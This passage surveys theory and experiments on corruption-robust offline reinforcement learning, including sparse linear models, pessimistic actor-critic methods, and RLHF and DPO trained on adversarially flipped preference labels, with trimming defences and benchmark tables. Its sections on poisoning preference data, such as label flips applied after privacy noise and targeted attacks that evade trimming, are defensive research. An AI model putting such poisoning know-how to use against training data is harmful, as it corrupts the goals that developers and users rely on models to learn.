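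Suppose one feature in the records always equals the average of 100 others. The data then have no variation in the direction that compares this feature with that average, so the ordinary κ is infinite if the optimal policy leads to cases where the two differ. But this direction involves 101 features. With s = 10, only directions with up to 20 features count, so κ can still be small.

Tran and colleagues also let each of the d features range from −1 to 1, whereas the earlier theorems require the whole feature vector to have length at most 1. The uniform coverage constant ξ therefore does not have to shrink as d grows. For example, if each feature is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability, ξ equals 1 for any d.

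The dHε lower bound still applies to sparse problems. In the earlier proof with 20 doses, at most two doses have a nonzero mean outcome. With a single visit, this is a sparse problem with s = 2, yet the loss is still of order dε. The loss depends on d through coverage, since ξ is at most 1/20, and κ is at least 20 for a policy that always gives the rare dose.

Under uniform coverage, value iteration still works without a bonus. Tran and colleagues combine it with an efficient sparse regression routine and prove that the error from corruption is of order H³s√ε/ξ. The sampling error is of order H³s/(ξ√N). It depends on d only through a logarithm, so the bound can be informative when d exceeds N.

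The corruption term in the sparse bound is not always smaller than the one in the non-sparse bound. On their scale, Tran and colleagues give the non-sparse bound of Zhang and colleagues as H³√d·ε/ξ. With s = 10 and ε = 0.0001, s√ε is 0.1, which is smaller than √d·ε only when d exceeds one million. Dividing all features by √d, so that they meet the original theorem's assumption, replaces √d with d, and the sparse term is then smaller once d exceeds 1,000. Under either conversion, the clear gain from sparsity is that the learner needs fewer records.

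### A bonus for every possible subset

Under partial coverage, robust value iteration subtracts a bonus that can average up to √(dκ) times the regression error along the comparison policy's path. A sparse version therefore has to replace d with s in this factor.

Let e = ŵ − w* be the error in the estimated weights. Both vectors have at most s nonzero entries, so e has at most 2s, in some set of features S̃. Only these features contribute to the error at a state-action pair, which gives

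|φ(s, a) · e| ≤ α √( φ_S̃ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ_S̃ ).

Here φ_S̃ is the feature vector with every coordinate outside S̃ set to zero, and α is an upper bound on √(eᵀΛe). If the learner knew S̃, the right-hand side would make a good bonus, because its average over the optimal policy's path is of order α√(κs).

But S̃ depends on the true weights, which the learner does not know. To be sure the bonus is large enough, the learner must take the maximum over every subset of 2s features. With d = 20,000 and s = 10, there are about 4 × 10⁶⁷ such subsets. The maximum for each patient comes from the subset that makes that patient's value look most uncertain. This subset can differ between patients, although the actual error involves the same subset for everyone.

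Tran and colleagues measure the excess in a simple case, where Λ is λ times the identity matrix and each feature is a fair coin toss between 0 and 1. In any fixed subset of 2s features, s are equal to 1 on average, so the squared penalty φ_S̃ᵀΛ⁻¹φ_S̃ averages s/λ. If d is large compared with 4s, nearly every patient has at least 2s features equal to 1. The maximum selects those features and comes to 2s/λ. The proposition states that the excess is at least

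(1 − 2e^(−d/8)) · s/λ.

Since λ is typically of order 1/√N, they argue, the excess grows with the number of records and makes the bound useless.

The example is weaker than this suggests, because the ideal penalty is also s/λ. The squared penalty only doubles, and the bonus, its square root, rises by about 40 per cent. Rarer features cause a much larger excess. Suppose that each of the 20,000 features equals 1 with probability 0.01. A fixed subset of 20 features then contains 0.2 ones on average, but a typical patient has about 200 ones among all the features, so the subset that gives the maximum nearly always contains 20. The squared penalty is 100 times too large, and the bonus at least ten times. This undermines the proof of a guarantee for value iteration but does not prove that value iteration would learn a bad policy.

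A smaller bonus that is large enough on average would not repair the proof. Overrated actions do harm along the path the policy takes, and greedy value iteration chooses its policy only after estimating the values. The learner therefore cannot know the path in advance, and can rule out the harm only by making sure that no state-action pair is overrated.

### Fixing the policy before judging it

In actor-critic methods, a critic estimates the value of the current policy, and a separate actor uses that estimate to improve the policy. *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill, 2021) developed a pessimistic version for clean data without sparsity. Tran and colleagues add sparsity and robust regression.

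1. Start with a policy that gives every action the same probability.
2. Hold the current policy π fixed. For any weights w_{h+1} that the critic might use at step h + 1, let R_h(w_{h+1}) be the weights that a robust sparse regression finds at step h. Its targets are the recorded reward plus the average value that w_{h+1} assigns to the next state when π chooses the action.
3. Among all sequences w_1, …, w_H, find the one that gives π the lowest value at the starting state. Each w_h may have at most s nonzero entries, its absolute values may add up to at most H − h + 1, and its distance from R_h(w_{h+1}), measured by √(eᵀΛ_he), may be at most α_h.
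4. In each state, multiply the probability of each action by exp(η φ(s, a) · w_h), where η is a small step size, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Return to line 2. After T rounds, output a policy that picks one of the T policies at random for each patient and follows it throughout.

If the critic's estimates are 0.6 for one dose and 0.4 for another, a round with η = 0.01 raises the odds of choosing the first over the second by only 0.2 per cent. A thousand such rounds raise them about sevenfold. The steps are small because the critic's estimates change along with the policy.

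To see why pessimism at the starting state is enough, imagine a modified clinic with the same transitions as the real one, but with rewards adjusted so that the critic's values for the current policy π_t are exactly right. Let V be a policy's value at the starting state in the real clinic, and V̂ its value in the modified one. The suboptimality gap of π_t is then

(V^π* − V̂^π*) + (V̂^π* − V̂^π_t) + (V̂^π_t − V^π_t).

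The last bracket is the amount by which the critic overestimates the value of π_t. If α_h is large enough, the true weights satisfy the conditions in line 3. The critic takes the lowest starting value among the weights that satisfy them, so its estimate cannot exceed the true value, and the bracket is never positive. This step concerns only the starting value of a policy that is already fixed, so the critic may still overestimate the values of other states and actions.

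The middle bracket is how much better the optimal policy does than π_t in the modified clinic. The actor's updates keep the average of this gap over all T rounds at order H²√(log|A|/T), where |A| is the number of actions, so running more rounds makes the average as small as desired.

The first bracket depends on how much the adjusted rewards differ from the real ones along the optimal policy's path. In a given round, the critic's error at each step is a single vector, so the same small set of features applies to every patient, and the average error is of order α_h√(κs). Because the set appears only in the proof, the algorithm never computes a bonus from it and does not need a maximum over subsets.

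Starting-state pessimism also subtracts less in problems without sparsity. Suppose a policy meets 100 types of patient equally often, the data contain equal numbers of each type, and the regression's root-mean-square error is at most 0.05. If all the error were in one type's estimate, that estimate would be off by 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. This could happen to any type, so a separate bonus for each type must be 0.5. The critic has to choose a single set of errors for all types together, within the 0.05 limit. The most harmful set makes every estimate 0.05 too high, so the critic subtracts only 0.05. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) uses the same principle with general function classes.

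One step in the sparse proof needs more care. Tran and colleagues apply the regression bound to each of the T policies and add up the probabilities of failure. This is valid for policies fixed in advance, but every policy after the first depends on the same data the regression uses. Zanette and colleagues avoid this problem by proving their bound for all policies in the class at once. A similar argument would probably work here and change only the sampling error.

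### What an efficient regression costs

Under partial coverage, the error that remains depends on the regression routine. The more accurate routine tries every way of discarding a fraction ε of the records and every choice of s features, then keeps the combination that fits best. Corruption adds order ε to its squared prediction error, but the search is intractable. The efficient routine, which Tran and colleagues take from Merad and Gaïffas, uses a form of gradient descent and limits the sum of the absolute weights instead of the number of features. Corruption adds order √ε to its squared error. The suboptimality gap depends on the square root of these errors, so it contains √ε for the first routine and ε^(1/4) for the second. The paper's introduction gives √(sε) for both, which disagrees with its theorem for the efficient routine.

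At ε = 0.0001, √ε is 0.01 and ε^(1/4) is 0.1, so the corruption error is ten times larger with the efficient algorithm. To lower ε^(1/4) to 0.01, the clinic would have to cut its false records from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million. The table gives the bounds for H = 1, s = 10 and κ = ξ = 1, without constants and logarithms.

| Coverage | Regression routine | Order of the corruption error | Size at ε = 0.0001 |
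|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Efficient | H³s√ε/ξ | 0.10 |
| Partial | Intractable | H³√(κsε) | 0.03 |
| Partial | Efficient | H³√(κs) · ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |

The bound for uniform coverage is larger than the bound for the intractable routine, even though uniform coverage is a stronger assumption. Tran and colleagues suspect that the efficient routine for uniform coverage is far from optimal, and a better one would directly improve the bound.

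Long episodes make all three bounds much weaker. With H = 10, the intractable version's bound is below the largest possible loss only when ε is less than one in 100,000, and the efficient version's only when ε is less than one in ten billion. The efficient version's bound is therefore uninformative if even one trajectory is false in a dataset of fewer than ten billion.

Under partial coverage, the sampling error also falls slowly, in proportion to N^(−1/4). With the intractable routine, it matches the corruption error only when N is of order s/ε², which is a billion trajectories in the example, and logarithmic factors raise this further. For datasets of ordinary size, sampling error would therefore contribute more to the bound than corruption. The method also needs ε and s as inputs, and the paper reports no experiments.

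### The sparsity constraint

Even with the efficient regression, the critic must find the lowest starting value among weights with at most s nonzero entries, and Tran and colleagues know of no polynomial-time method for this. Under uniform coverage they can drop this constraint, so the whole algorithm runs in polynomial time.

Leaving it out under partial coverage would replace √(κs) in the bound with √(κd), which is about 45 times larger when d = 20,000 and s = 10. Leaving it out also might not make the critic's problem easy to solve. In the method of Zanette and colleagues, the regression result is a linear function of the next step's weights, so the critic solves a convex program that standard software handles efficiently. The result of a robust sparse regression is generally not linear in those weights.

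Sparse regression is difficult even with clean data and a single decision step. Chandrasekaran, Meka and Stavropoulos (2025), in *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports*, note that trying every subset takes about d^s operations, which is 10⁴³ in the example. Earlier polynomial-time methods that work with far fewer than d records all make extra assumptions about the features. Their method needs almost no such assumption if the relevant features are a random subset of all features. The result covers ordinary regression without an adversary, so it does not solve the critic's problem.

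Another relaxation would let the critic use more than s features. For clean least squares, known algorithms come close to the best s-feature fit by using a number of features proportional to s times a condition number. The condition number compares the largest and smallest effects that sparse weight vectors of equal length can have on the predictions. *The Condition-Number Barrier in Sparse Least Squares* (Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff, 2026) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can replace the condition number with a smaller power of it, assuming the small-set expansion hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard it is to find weakly connected groups in networks. Partial coverage doesn't limit the condition number, so the critic might need almost all the features. Tran and colleagues conjecture that an efficient critic will require a further assumption about the data distribution.

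## Learning a reward model from corrupted human preferences

So far, every record has included a reward, though some rewards were false. In many problems nobody can put a number on how well a decision turned out, but people can say which of two outcomes they prefer. A clinic might show a doctor two patients' complete courses of treatment and ask which went better. The learner has to infer the rewards from the answers before it can look for a policy, and an adversary who switches some answers can make it pursue the wrong goal.

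### From comparisons to rewards

Each record now contains two trajectories, τ⁰ and τ¹, and a label for the one that a person preferred. The standard assumption, which Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952, is that the person prefers τ¹ with probability

σ( r(τ¹) − r(τ⁰) ),  where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

and r(τ) is the total reward along τ. Two equally good trajectories each win half the time. A trajectory that is better by 1 wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that is better by 2 wins 88 per cent. If rewards are linear, r(τ¹) − r(τ⁰) is a weighted sum of the differences x = φ(τ¹) − φ(τ⁰), where φ(τ) lists the features of all H visits one after another. Estimating the weights θ is then a logistic regression with Hd unknowns.

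Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) collects such comparisons, fits a reward model to them, and looks for a policy that earns a high reward according to that model. Developers of language models use it widely, with the user's prompt as the state and the language model's answer as the action.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024, revised July 2026), by Debmalya Mandal and four co-authors, was the first to prove guarantees for this problem when an adversary has altered a fixed set of comparisons. The adversary inspects all N comparisons and can alter both the labels and the trajectories in up to εN of them. The cumulative corruption ζ has no counterpart here, because preference data contain no rewards from which to form regression targets, as *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points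 out.

The adversary can still concentrate its changes on a rare action. Suppose a clinic has 20 equally good doses and 10,000 comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. Each dose appears in about 1,000 comparisons and wins about 500. An adversary with ε = 1 per cent can switch 100 of one dose's losses to wins, which raises its apparent win rate to 60 per cent. The learner then overestimates that dose's reward by about ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4.

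### Dropping the records that fit worst

Mandal and colleagues estimate the reward weights by trimmed maximum likelihood. Ordinary maximum likelihood chooses the θ that makes the recorded labels most probable. The trimmed version also chooses which records to believe:

maximise, over θ and over all sets S of (1 − ε)N records, the sum of log P_θ(label | x) over the records in S.

Suppose that 1,000 doctors compare the same two courses of treatment, which differ by 2 in total reward, so about 880 prefer the better one. An adversary switches 100 of these labels, leaving 780 against 220, and ordinary maximum likelihood estimates a difference of ln(780/220) ≈ 1.27. With ε = 0.1, the trimmed version drops 100 of the 220 labels that favour the worse course, because they fit worst, and estimates ln(780/120) ≈ 1.87. But without an adversary, the same rule would have treated 100 of the 120 honest minority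 labels as errors and dropped them, giving an estimate of 3.78.

Trying every possible S would take far too long, so the algorithm alternates between keeping the (1 − ε)N records that are most probable under the current weights and refitting the weights to those records. It stops once a round improves the likelihood by less than ε². This finds a point where small changes no longer help, which may not be the best solution but is enough for the proof. Alternation handles only false labels. Because the adversary may also falsify trajectories, before alternating the algorithm estimates the covariance of x robustly, rescales the data so that all directions vary equally, and filters out extreme records.

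In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) treat corrupted labels as sparse outliers. They add a penalty to the likelihood to keep the number of suspected outliers small. They bound the error of the reward model but not the loss of the final policy.

Once Mandal and colleagues have the estimated weights, they compute rewards from them and pass the data to R-LSVI, the robust value iteration of Zhang and colleagues. Under uniform coverage, the suboptimality gap is of order

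(H³ + √(Hd))/ξ · ε · exp( 2L + √(log(1/(2δε))) ),

where L is the largest possible length of φ(τ) and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The square root in the exponent makes the bound slightly worse than linear in ε. With δ = 0.05, reducing ε from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent divides the bound by about 46 instead of 100.

If no feature vector is longer than L and the learner discards records that break this limit, ordinary maximum likelihood performs equally well. A record of bounded length can change the slope of the average log-likelihood by at most order L/N, so εN false records can change it by at most order εL. Under uniform coverage, the log-likelihood curves enough in every direction to limit the resulting error to order ε/ξ, times a factor that depends on L. This bound is exactly linear in ε. Similarly, ordinary least squares was good enough for bounded rewards in robust value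 iteration.

The uniform coverage condition cannot hold as Mandal and colleagues state it, because the covariance matrix of x always has a smallest eigenvalue of zero. A comparison depends only on the difference between two total rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward at some visit changes no label. In a tabular MDP, each trajectory has a single 1 among its features at each visit, so the entries of x for that visit add up to zero, and the data never vary in the direction that raises all cells together. The same holds in every linear MDP, because transition probabilities add up to 1 and so φ(s, a) · Σ μ(s′) = 1 for every state and action. The natural remedy is to require coverage only in the remaining directions. The missing directions don't affect how policies rank, since they add the same amount to the value of every policy. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust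 Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) deals with the ambiguity by requiring the reward weights to add up to zero.

### When nearly everyone agrees

When episodes are long, the factor exp(2L) can be much larger than the others in the bound. This is because a label carries little information when one trajectory is far better than the other. Almost everyone prefers the better one whether the difference in reward is 5 or 10, so the estimate of that difference depends on the few who do not. The table shows how the estimate changes when an adversary switches 0.1 per cent of the labels on one comparison to favour the worse trajectory.

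| True difference in reward | Share preferring the better trajectory | Estimated difference after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.004 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.99 |
| 5 | 99.33% | 4.86 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 6.86 |

If each visit's feature vector has length at most 1, L can be as large as √H. At that value, the factor exp(2L) is about 560 for H = 10 and nearly 500 million for H = 100. The paper's summary of its results omits this factor.

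The true factor could be larger, because the proof assumes that total rewards differ by at most L. That would follow if θ had length at most 1, but the algorithm allows lengths up to √(Hd). If we assume only that each mean reward lies between 0 and 1, totals can differ by as much as H, and the factor is about e^H, or 22,000 for H = 10.

These are worst cases, in which all the comparisons that matter are one-sided. A clinic that chooses which courses to compare could avoid much of the problem by pairing courses of similar quality, because each false label moves the estimate least in those comparisons.

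### A policy that holds up under the worst reward model

With partial coverage, very different reward models can fit the comparisons about equally well. Mandal and colleagues therefore keep a whole set of models. A model belongs to the set if its average log-likelihood on the data is within a certain slack of the estimate's. The slack is 6εH√d plus a term that vanishes as N grows. They then look for the policy π that maximises

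min over θ in the set of [ V^π(θ) − V^ref(θ) ],

where V^π(θ) is the value of π if θ gives the true rewards, and V^ref(θ) is the value of a fixed reference policy. Subtracting the reference value is necessary because the comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant.

This is also a form of pessimism, but it penalizes whole reward models instead of single actions. If the comparisons are not enough to tell whether a rare dose is better or worse than the usual one, the set includes a reward model in which the rare dose is worse, so a policy that prescribes it scores badly.

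The slack is large enough that even a little corruption can leave the learner with no reason to depart from the reference policy. A model that gives every trajectory the same reward predicts each label with probability one half, so its average log-likelihood is −0.69. No model's average can exceed zero, so once the slack reaches 0.69, the set must contain this constant-reward model. No policy can then have a worst case above zero, and the reference policy already achieves zero. With H = 10 and d = 20, the slack reaches 0.69 when ε is about 0.26 per cent.

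Learning the rewards requires data that cover the differences between trajectories of the comparison policy and trajectories of the reference policy. Learning the transitions requires data that cover the states and actions themselves. If both courses in every pair begin with the same dose, the records show how patients respond to that dose but not whether another dose would have earned a higher reward at that visit. Mandal and colleagues assume that the relative condition number is finite for both kinds of coverage, and κ denotes the larger of the two numbers.

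### Learning from values or from slopes

Finding the best policy for the worst model directly is hard, so the algorithm reverses the order and searches for the reward model under which the best policy gains least over the reference policy. For linear models, both orders give the same optimal value. The best achievable value V*(θ) is also convex in θ, so the algorithm can repeatedly move θ downhill and project it back into the set. Each move requires the slope of V*(θ), and the two results for partial coverage differ in how the algorithm gets it.

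R-LSVI returns a policy and an estimate of its value, but not the slope of that value with respect to θ. The algorithm estimates the slope by changing θ by a small amount c in many random directions and observing how the value changes. If each value is off by up to f, the slope is off by about f/c. A larger c reduces this error, but the algorithm then measures the slope of a smoothed version of the function, which adds an error of order c. The best choice is c = √f, which gives a total error of order √f, or about 0.2 when f = 0.01. Since f is of order √ε for R-LSVI under partial coverage, the final error is of order ε^(1/4).

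The alternative is a learner that returns the slope of V* directly. The value of a fixed policy is linear in θ, and its slope is the policy's average feature vector. The slope of V* at any θ is therefore the average feature vector of the best policy for θ. Mandal and colleagues build a new robust learner that returns this vector along with the policy. It writes the decision problem as a linear program and solves it by gradient steps, using a robust mean to estimate each gradient from the corrupted data. The robust mean's error is of order √ε, and because this error is not divided by a small c, the final rate is also √ε.

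The new learner needs another form of coverage. The generalised coverage ratio, called ρ here, is roughly

ρ = E_π̃[φ]ᵀ Λ⁻² E_π̃[φ],

where Λ is the feature covariance in the data. In a table with a single visit, this is the sum of the squared ratios between policy visits and data frequency. For a policy that always gives a dose with a 5 per cent share, κ is 20 and ρ is 400. With general features, neither condition implies the other. Because ρ involves only the average feature vector, a feature that is +1 for half the patients and −1 for the other half adds nothing to it, even if the data never contain that feature, whereas κ would be infinite. But ρ contains Λ⁻², so like the linear bonus in robust value iteration it can be enormous even for the policy that collected the data.

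The table lists the three results. The constant χ is the largest change in estimated reward difference per unit change in preference probability. It is 4 for evenly matched trajectories and about e^H if totals can differ by H, so the exponential factor returns here under another name. (Mandal and colleagues write α for κ, κ for χ and ν for ρ.)

| Coverage | What the robust learner returns | Order of the gap | Effect of dividing ε by 100 |
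|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, ξ | Policy | (H³ + √(Hd))/ξ · exp(2L) · ε, nearly | Divides it by about 46 |
| Relative condition number, κ | Policy and value | H²dχ√(κε) + H^(5/4)d^(3/4)(κε)^(1/4) | Divides it by 3 to 10 |
| Generalised ratio, ρ, with finite κ | Policy and slope | ρχH²d^(3/2)√ε | Divides it by 10 |

A bound with a better power of ε can still be larger. With H = 10, d = 20, all three coverage and link constants set to 1 and other constants omitted, the value-only bound falls below the largest possible loss when fewer than one comparison in 380,000 is false. For the learner that returns slopes, the bound falls below that loss when fewer than one in 800,000 is false, and it is smaller than the value-only bound only below about one in three million. Using slopes does greatly reduce computation. At ε = 1 per cent, the value-only method calls R-LSVI on the order of 10¹⁴ times, while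 the other method makes about 100/ρ calls to its learner.

The algorithm finds the least favourable reward model and returns a policy that is best for that model. Both proofs treat this policy as nearly the best in the worst case, which does not hold in general. Suppose dose B certainly gains 0.1 over the reference, while dose A might gain anything from −0.5 to 0.5. The descent lowers A's assumed gain only until A no longer beats B, and it may stop where the two tie. Prescribing A is then a best policy for that model, although its worst case is a loss of 0.5. The slope version could probably be repaired by outputting a policy chosen at random from all rounds, as Tran and colleagues do in their sparse method. Zhou and colleagues had already written in 2025 that the paper's original results were either suboptimal or rested on proofs with gaps.

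There is little experimental evidence to compare with the bounds. The only simulations Mandal and colleagues mention are preliminary ones on a large grid world, and the July 2026 revision of their paper does not include the results. They leave a test on language-model fine-tuning to future work.

### False labels and privacy noise

An adversary can often change only the labels, not the trajectories. Zhou and colleagues study this case with a single decision per record. Each record contains a prompt, two answers, and a label, and an adversary may have switched the label in up to a fraction ε of the records. The study covers both RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model.

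DPO starts from the fact that RLHF usually penalises a policy for departing from a reference policy. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp( r(s, a)/β ).

Solving for the reward gives r(s, a) = β ln( π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when someone compares two answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons can train the policy directly. For example, if β is 0.1 and the new policy triples the reference policy's odds of one answer against another, the implied difference in reward is 0.1 × ln 3 ≈ 0.11.

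The labels follow a logistic regression in RLHF with linear rewards and in DPO with answer probabilities proportional to exp(θ · φ). Zhou and colleagues can therefore bound either policy's loss in terms of the error in the estimated weights. For RLHF without pessimism, the loss is at most twice the length of that error. With pessimism, it is at most 2√3 · Γ · √(dκ), where Γ bounds the error in the directions that the data cover. The bound for robust value iteration has the same factor √(dκ). For DPO with noisy labels, the sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with n comparisons. An earlier analysis, which assumed a weaker form of corruption, obtained only n^(−1/4). At n = 10,000, ignoring constants, these rates give 0.01 and 0.1.

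Labels may also be made wrong on purpose, to protect the privacy of the people who gave them. In randomised response, a survey technique from 1965, each person's answer is recorded correctly with some known probability and reversed otherwise. Nobody who reads the dataset can be sure what any one person answered, but the learner can correct for the noise on average.

Zhou and colleagues show that an adversary does more harm by changing labels after this step than before it. Suppose that 60 per cent of people prefer answer A and the mechanism records each preference correctly with probability 0.75. The expected share of labels for A is then 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.55. The learner recovers the true share by subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.5, and this division doubles any change the adversary made to the share after the mechanism recorded the labels.

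- **Corruption before the noise:** an adversary who switches 5 per cent of the original answers to A raises the true share to 65 per cent and the recorded share to 57.5 per cent. The learner infers 65 per cent.
- **Corruption after the noise:** an adversary who switches 5 per cent of the recorded labels raises the recorded share to 60 per cent. The learner infers 70 per cent.

In the first case, the noise weakens the effect of false and honest answers alike, and the correction restores both. In the second case, the correction amplifies false labels that the noise never weakened. This doubles the damage in this example, and the damage grows as privacy becomes stricter. If the mechanism recorded preferences correctly only 55 per cent of the time, the learner would divide by 0.1, and the same corruption budget could shift its estimate by 50 percentage points. The linear theory does not cover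 large language models, but Zhou and colleagues also found the difference between the two cases in experiments with GPT2-large.

This means the stored labels need more protection than the people who supply them, at least if an attacker could reach as many labels as people.

### A limited number of flipped labels in direct preference optimisation

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, ask how to defend DPO against an adversary who reverses at most K of the N labels. Their method relies on the fact that, for policies with probabilities proportional to exp(θ · φ), reversing a label changes that comparison's contribution to the training gradient by exactly βv, where v is the difference between the features of the two answers. This change doesn't depend on θ, so the learner can calculate before training how much each label could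 matter if it were false. The resulting score, β‖v‖, is the same whether or not the adversary reversed the label.

Their first defence, Trim-K, deletes the K comparisons with the highest scores. The second, Soft-Trim-K, keeps them at reduced weight, giving the least weight to the highest score. Both methods ignore the labels when choosing which comparisons to delete or downweight, whereas trimmed maximum likelihood drops records that disagree with the fitted model. Like Ye's weights, Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K limit the damage a false record can do without trying to identify it.

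Trimming also discards honest information. Yang and colleagues bound the two effects separately. If δ_K denotes the highest score among the comparisons that remain, the average gradient differs from the clean one by at most

(Kδ_K + sum of the K highest scores)/N + Kδ_K/(N − K).

The first part accounts for the loss of honest comparisons, and the second for the flipped comparisons that survive. Dividing the total by the curvature of the training objective bounds the error in θ for any length of training, as long as training stays within a bounded region. The curvature can be very small, so the paper also studies versions that add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty adds curvature but introduces its own bias.

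The formula does not show that trimming is better than no defence. Without a defence, K flips change the average gradient by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N, which is already one of the terms above. If all scores are equal and K is 30 per cent of N, the bound is 0.3 times the score without a defence and 1.03 times the score with trimming. Trimming can give the smaller bound if the deleted comparisons would have moved θ in the same direction as the rest, because the first part of the formula is then close to zero. Even then, at K = 0.3N, the scores of the deleted comparisons must average more than 1.4 times δ_K. Yang and colleagues state that their guarantee does not rank the methods.

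The main experiment used 160,000 training comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, with 384 text features per answer. The policies were linear in these features, so the experiment did not train a language model. Two attacks each reversed 48,000 labels, or 30 per cent. One reversed the labels of the comparisons with the highest scores, and the other reversed labels to push the policy towards a target chosen by the attacker. The table gives the KL divergence from a policy trained on clean data, measured over 100 candidate answers per prompt. Zero means the two policies are identical.

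| Attack | No trimming | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Chosen target, all methods with the extra penalty | 0.1296 | 0.1176 | 0.1232 |

The first attack favours trimming the most, because it concentrates on the comparisons that trimming deletes. Against the targeted attack, trimming reduced the divergence by only 9 per cent, and soft trimming reduced it by 5 per cent. An attacker who knows about the defence would have little reason to choose the first attack.

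Yang and colleagues call 30 per cent a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. In further tests on three datasets, the penalised versions of both defences came closer to the clean policy than plain DPO did when the attacker reversed 20 to 30 per cent of the labels. With fewer flips, the defence's own bias could outweigh the damage from the attack. The learner must also supply K. The guarantee no longer applies if K is too low, and the learner gives up more honest data than necessary if it is too high.

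### Several agents with their own preferences

Many problems involve several decision-makers, such as vehicles that share a road. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* extends the single-agent analysis to this case. Each record contains two joint trajectories and n labels, one for each agent's preference, and the adversary may completely alter a fraction ε of the records.

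Each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so the goal is now a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. The suboptimality gap is replaced by the Nash gap of a joint policy, which is the sum, over all agents, of what each could gain by such a change.

The paper's weaker condition, unilateral coverage, requires data on one equilibrium and on every change that a single agent could make to it. Data on the equilibrium alone is not enough, because the learner must also know that no agent gains by deviating alone. With three agents, ten actions each and one decision, there are 1,000 joint actions. If each agent always takes the same action in the equilibrium, unilateral coverage requires data on 28 of these joint actions, which are the equilibrium itself and nine alternatives for each agent.

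| Goal | Coverage | Order of the corruption error | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Uniform | Hnε/ξ, nearly | Intractable |
| Nash equilibrium | Unilateral | H^(5/2)nd^(3/4)√ε/√C | Intractable |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | Unilateral | H^(5/2)nd^(3/4)√ε/√C | Quasi-polynomial time |

C measures unilateral coverage, with smaller values meaning worse coverage. The powers of ε match the best single-agent results, and the factor n appears because the gap adds up over agents. The uniform case uses trimmed maximum likelihood for each agent's rewards. Its coverage condition must be corrected in the same way as before, since comparisons again reveal only reward differences. For two agents, H = 10, d = 20 and C = 1, the unilateral bound falls below the largest possible gap of 20 only when fewer than one record in about 90,000 is false.

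The single-agent method for achieving a √ε rate does not extend to games with several agents, because the linear program it uses has no known equivalent there. The new method searches for the worst-case reward model with a cruder gradient, computed from the difference between the average features of the two policies that generated the data. This gradient is biased, but at an equilibrium the bias is small enough to preserve the √ε rate.

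The first two algorithms are intractable because they estimate the gap for every joint policy and pick the smallest, and because finding a Nash equilibrium is hard in general even with perfect knowledge of the game. The third finds a coarse correlated equilibrium instead, which takes quasi-polynomial time, growing faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. In this equilibrium, a coordinator draws a joint plan at random and gives each agent its part, and no agent would gain by deciding beforehand to ignore the coordinator and follow its own policy. This is a weaker form of stability than a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that has already seen its part of the plan may still prefer to do something else.

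## What happens to neural-network learners on corrupted benchmarks

For a ten-visit problem with 20 features, the partial-coverage bound for robust value iteration is informative only if fewer than one record in 40,000 is corrupted. Tests with neural networks usually corrupt 30 per cent of the records, and some learners still do well. Rui Yang, Han Zhong and five colleagues set the pattern for these tests in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, the source of the UWMSG retest described earlier. They found that implicit Q-learning (IQL), a general-purpose offline method, handled corruption better than several methods built around pessimism. They then made three changes to IQL to make it more robust.

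### Four kinds of corruption

The data come from the three simulated robots that Ye used. A learning algorithm generated the data while it was still improving, so they mix poor and competent behaviour. Yang, Zhong and colleagues picked 30 per cent of the records at random and corrupted one element in each: the state, the action, the reward or the next state. They call corruption of the next state "dynamics corruption".

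The random version added noise of up to one standard deviation to every coordinate of a state or action, and replaced rewards with numbers drawn from between −30 and 30. The adversarial version used value estimates from another learner, trained on the clean data, to search within the same limits for the change that made a state, action or next state look worst. For rewards, it reversed the sign.

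The comparison included behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions and ignores rewards. It also included MSG, the method behind UWMSG, and EDAC, both of which penalise disagreement among their Q-networks. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of actions that the data do not support. IQL and the related SQL imitate the recorded actions but give more weight to the better ones. The table shows scores under random corruption, averaged over the three robots, where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert.

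| Corrupted element | Cloning | EDAC | MSG | CQL | SQL | IQL | Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 22 | 1 | 2 | 24 | 3 | 34 | 39 |
| Action | 26 | 77 | 38 | 51 | 64 | 63 | 73 |
| Reward | 24 | 15 | 20 | 58 | 43 | 59 | 71 |
| Next state | 24 | 1 | 7 | 10 | 25 | 19 | 58 |
| Average | 24 | 24 | 17 | 36 | 34 | 44 | 60 |
| Average, adversarial version | 21 | 22 | 14 | 27 | 26 | 33 | 56 |

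Corrupted states and next states did the most damage. EDAC had the best score when only actions were corrupted, but scored almost nothing when states or next states were corrupted. On Walker2d, EDAC and MSG did badly even with 10 per cent of the records corrupted, unless the corruption affected only actions.

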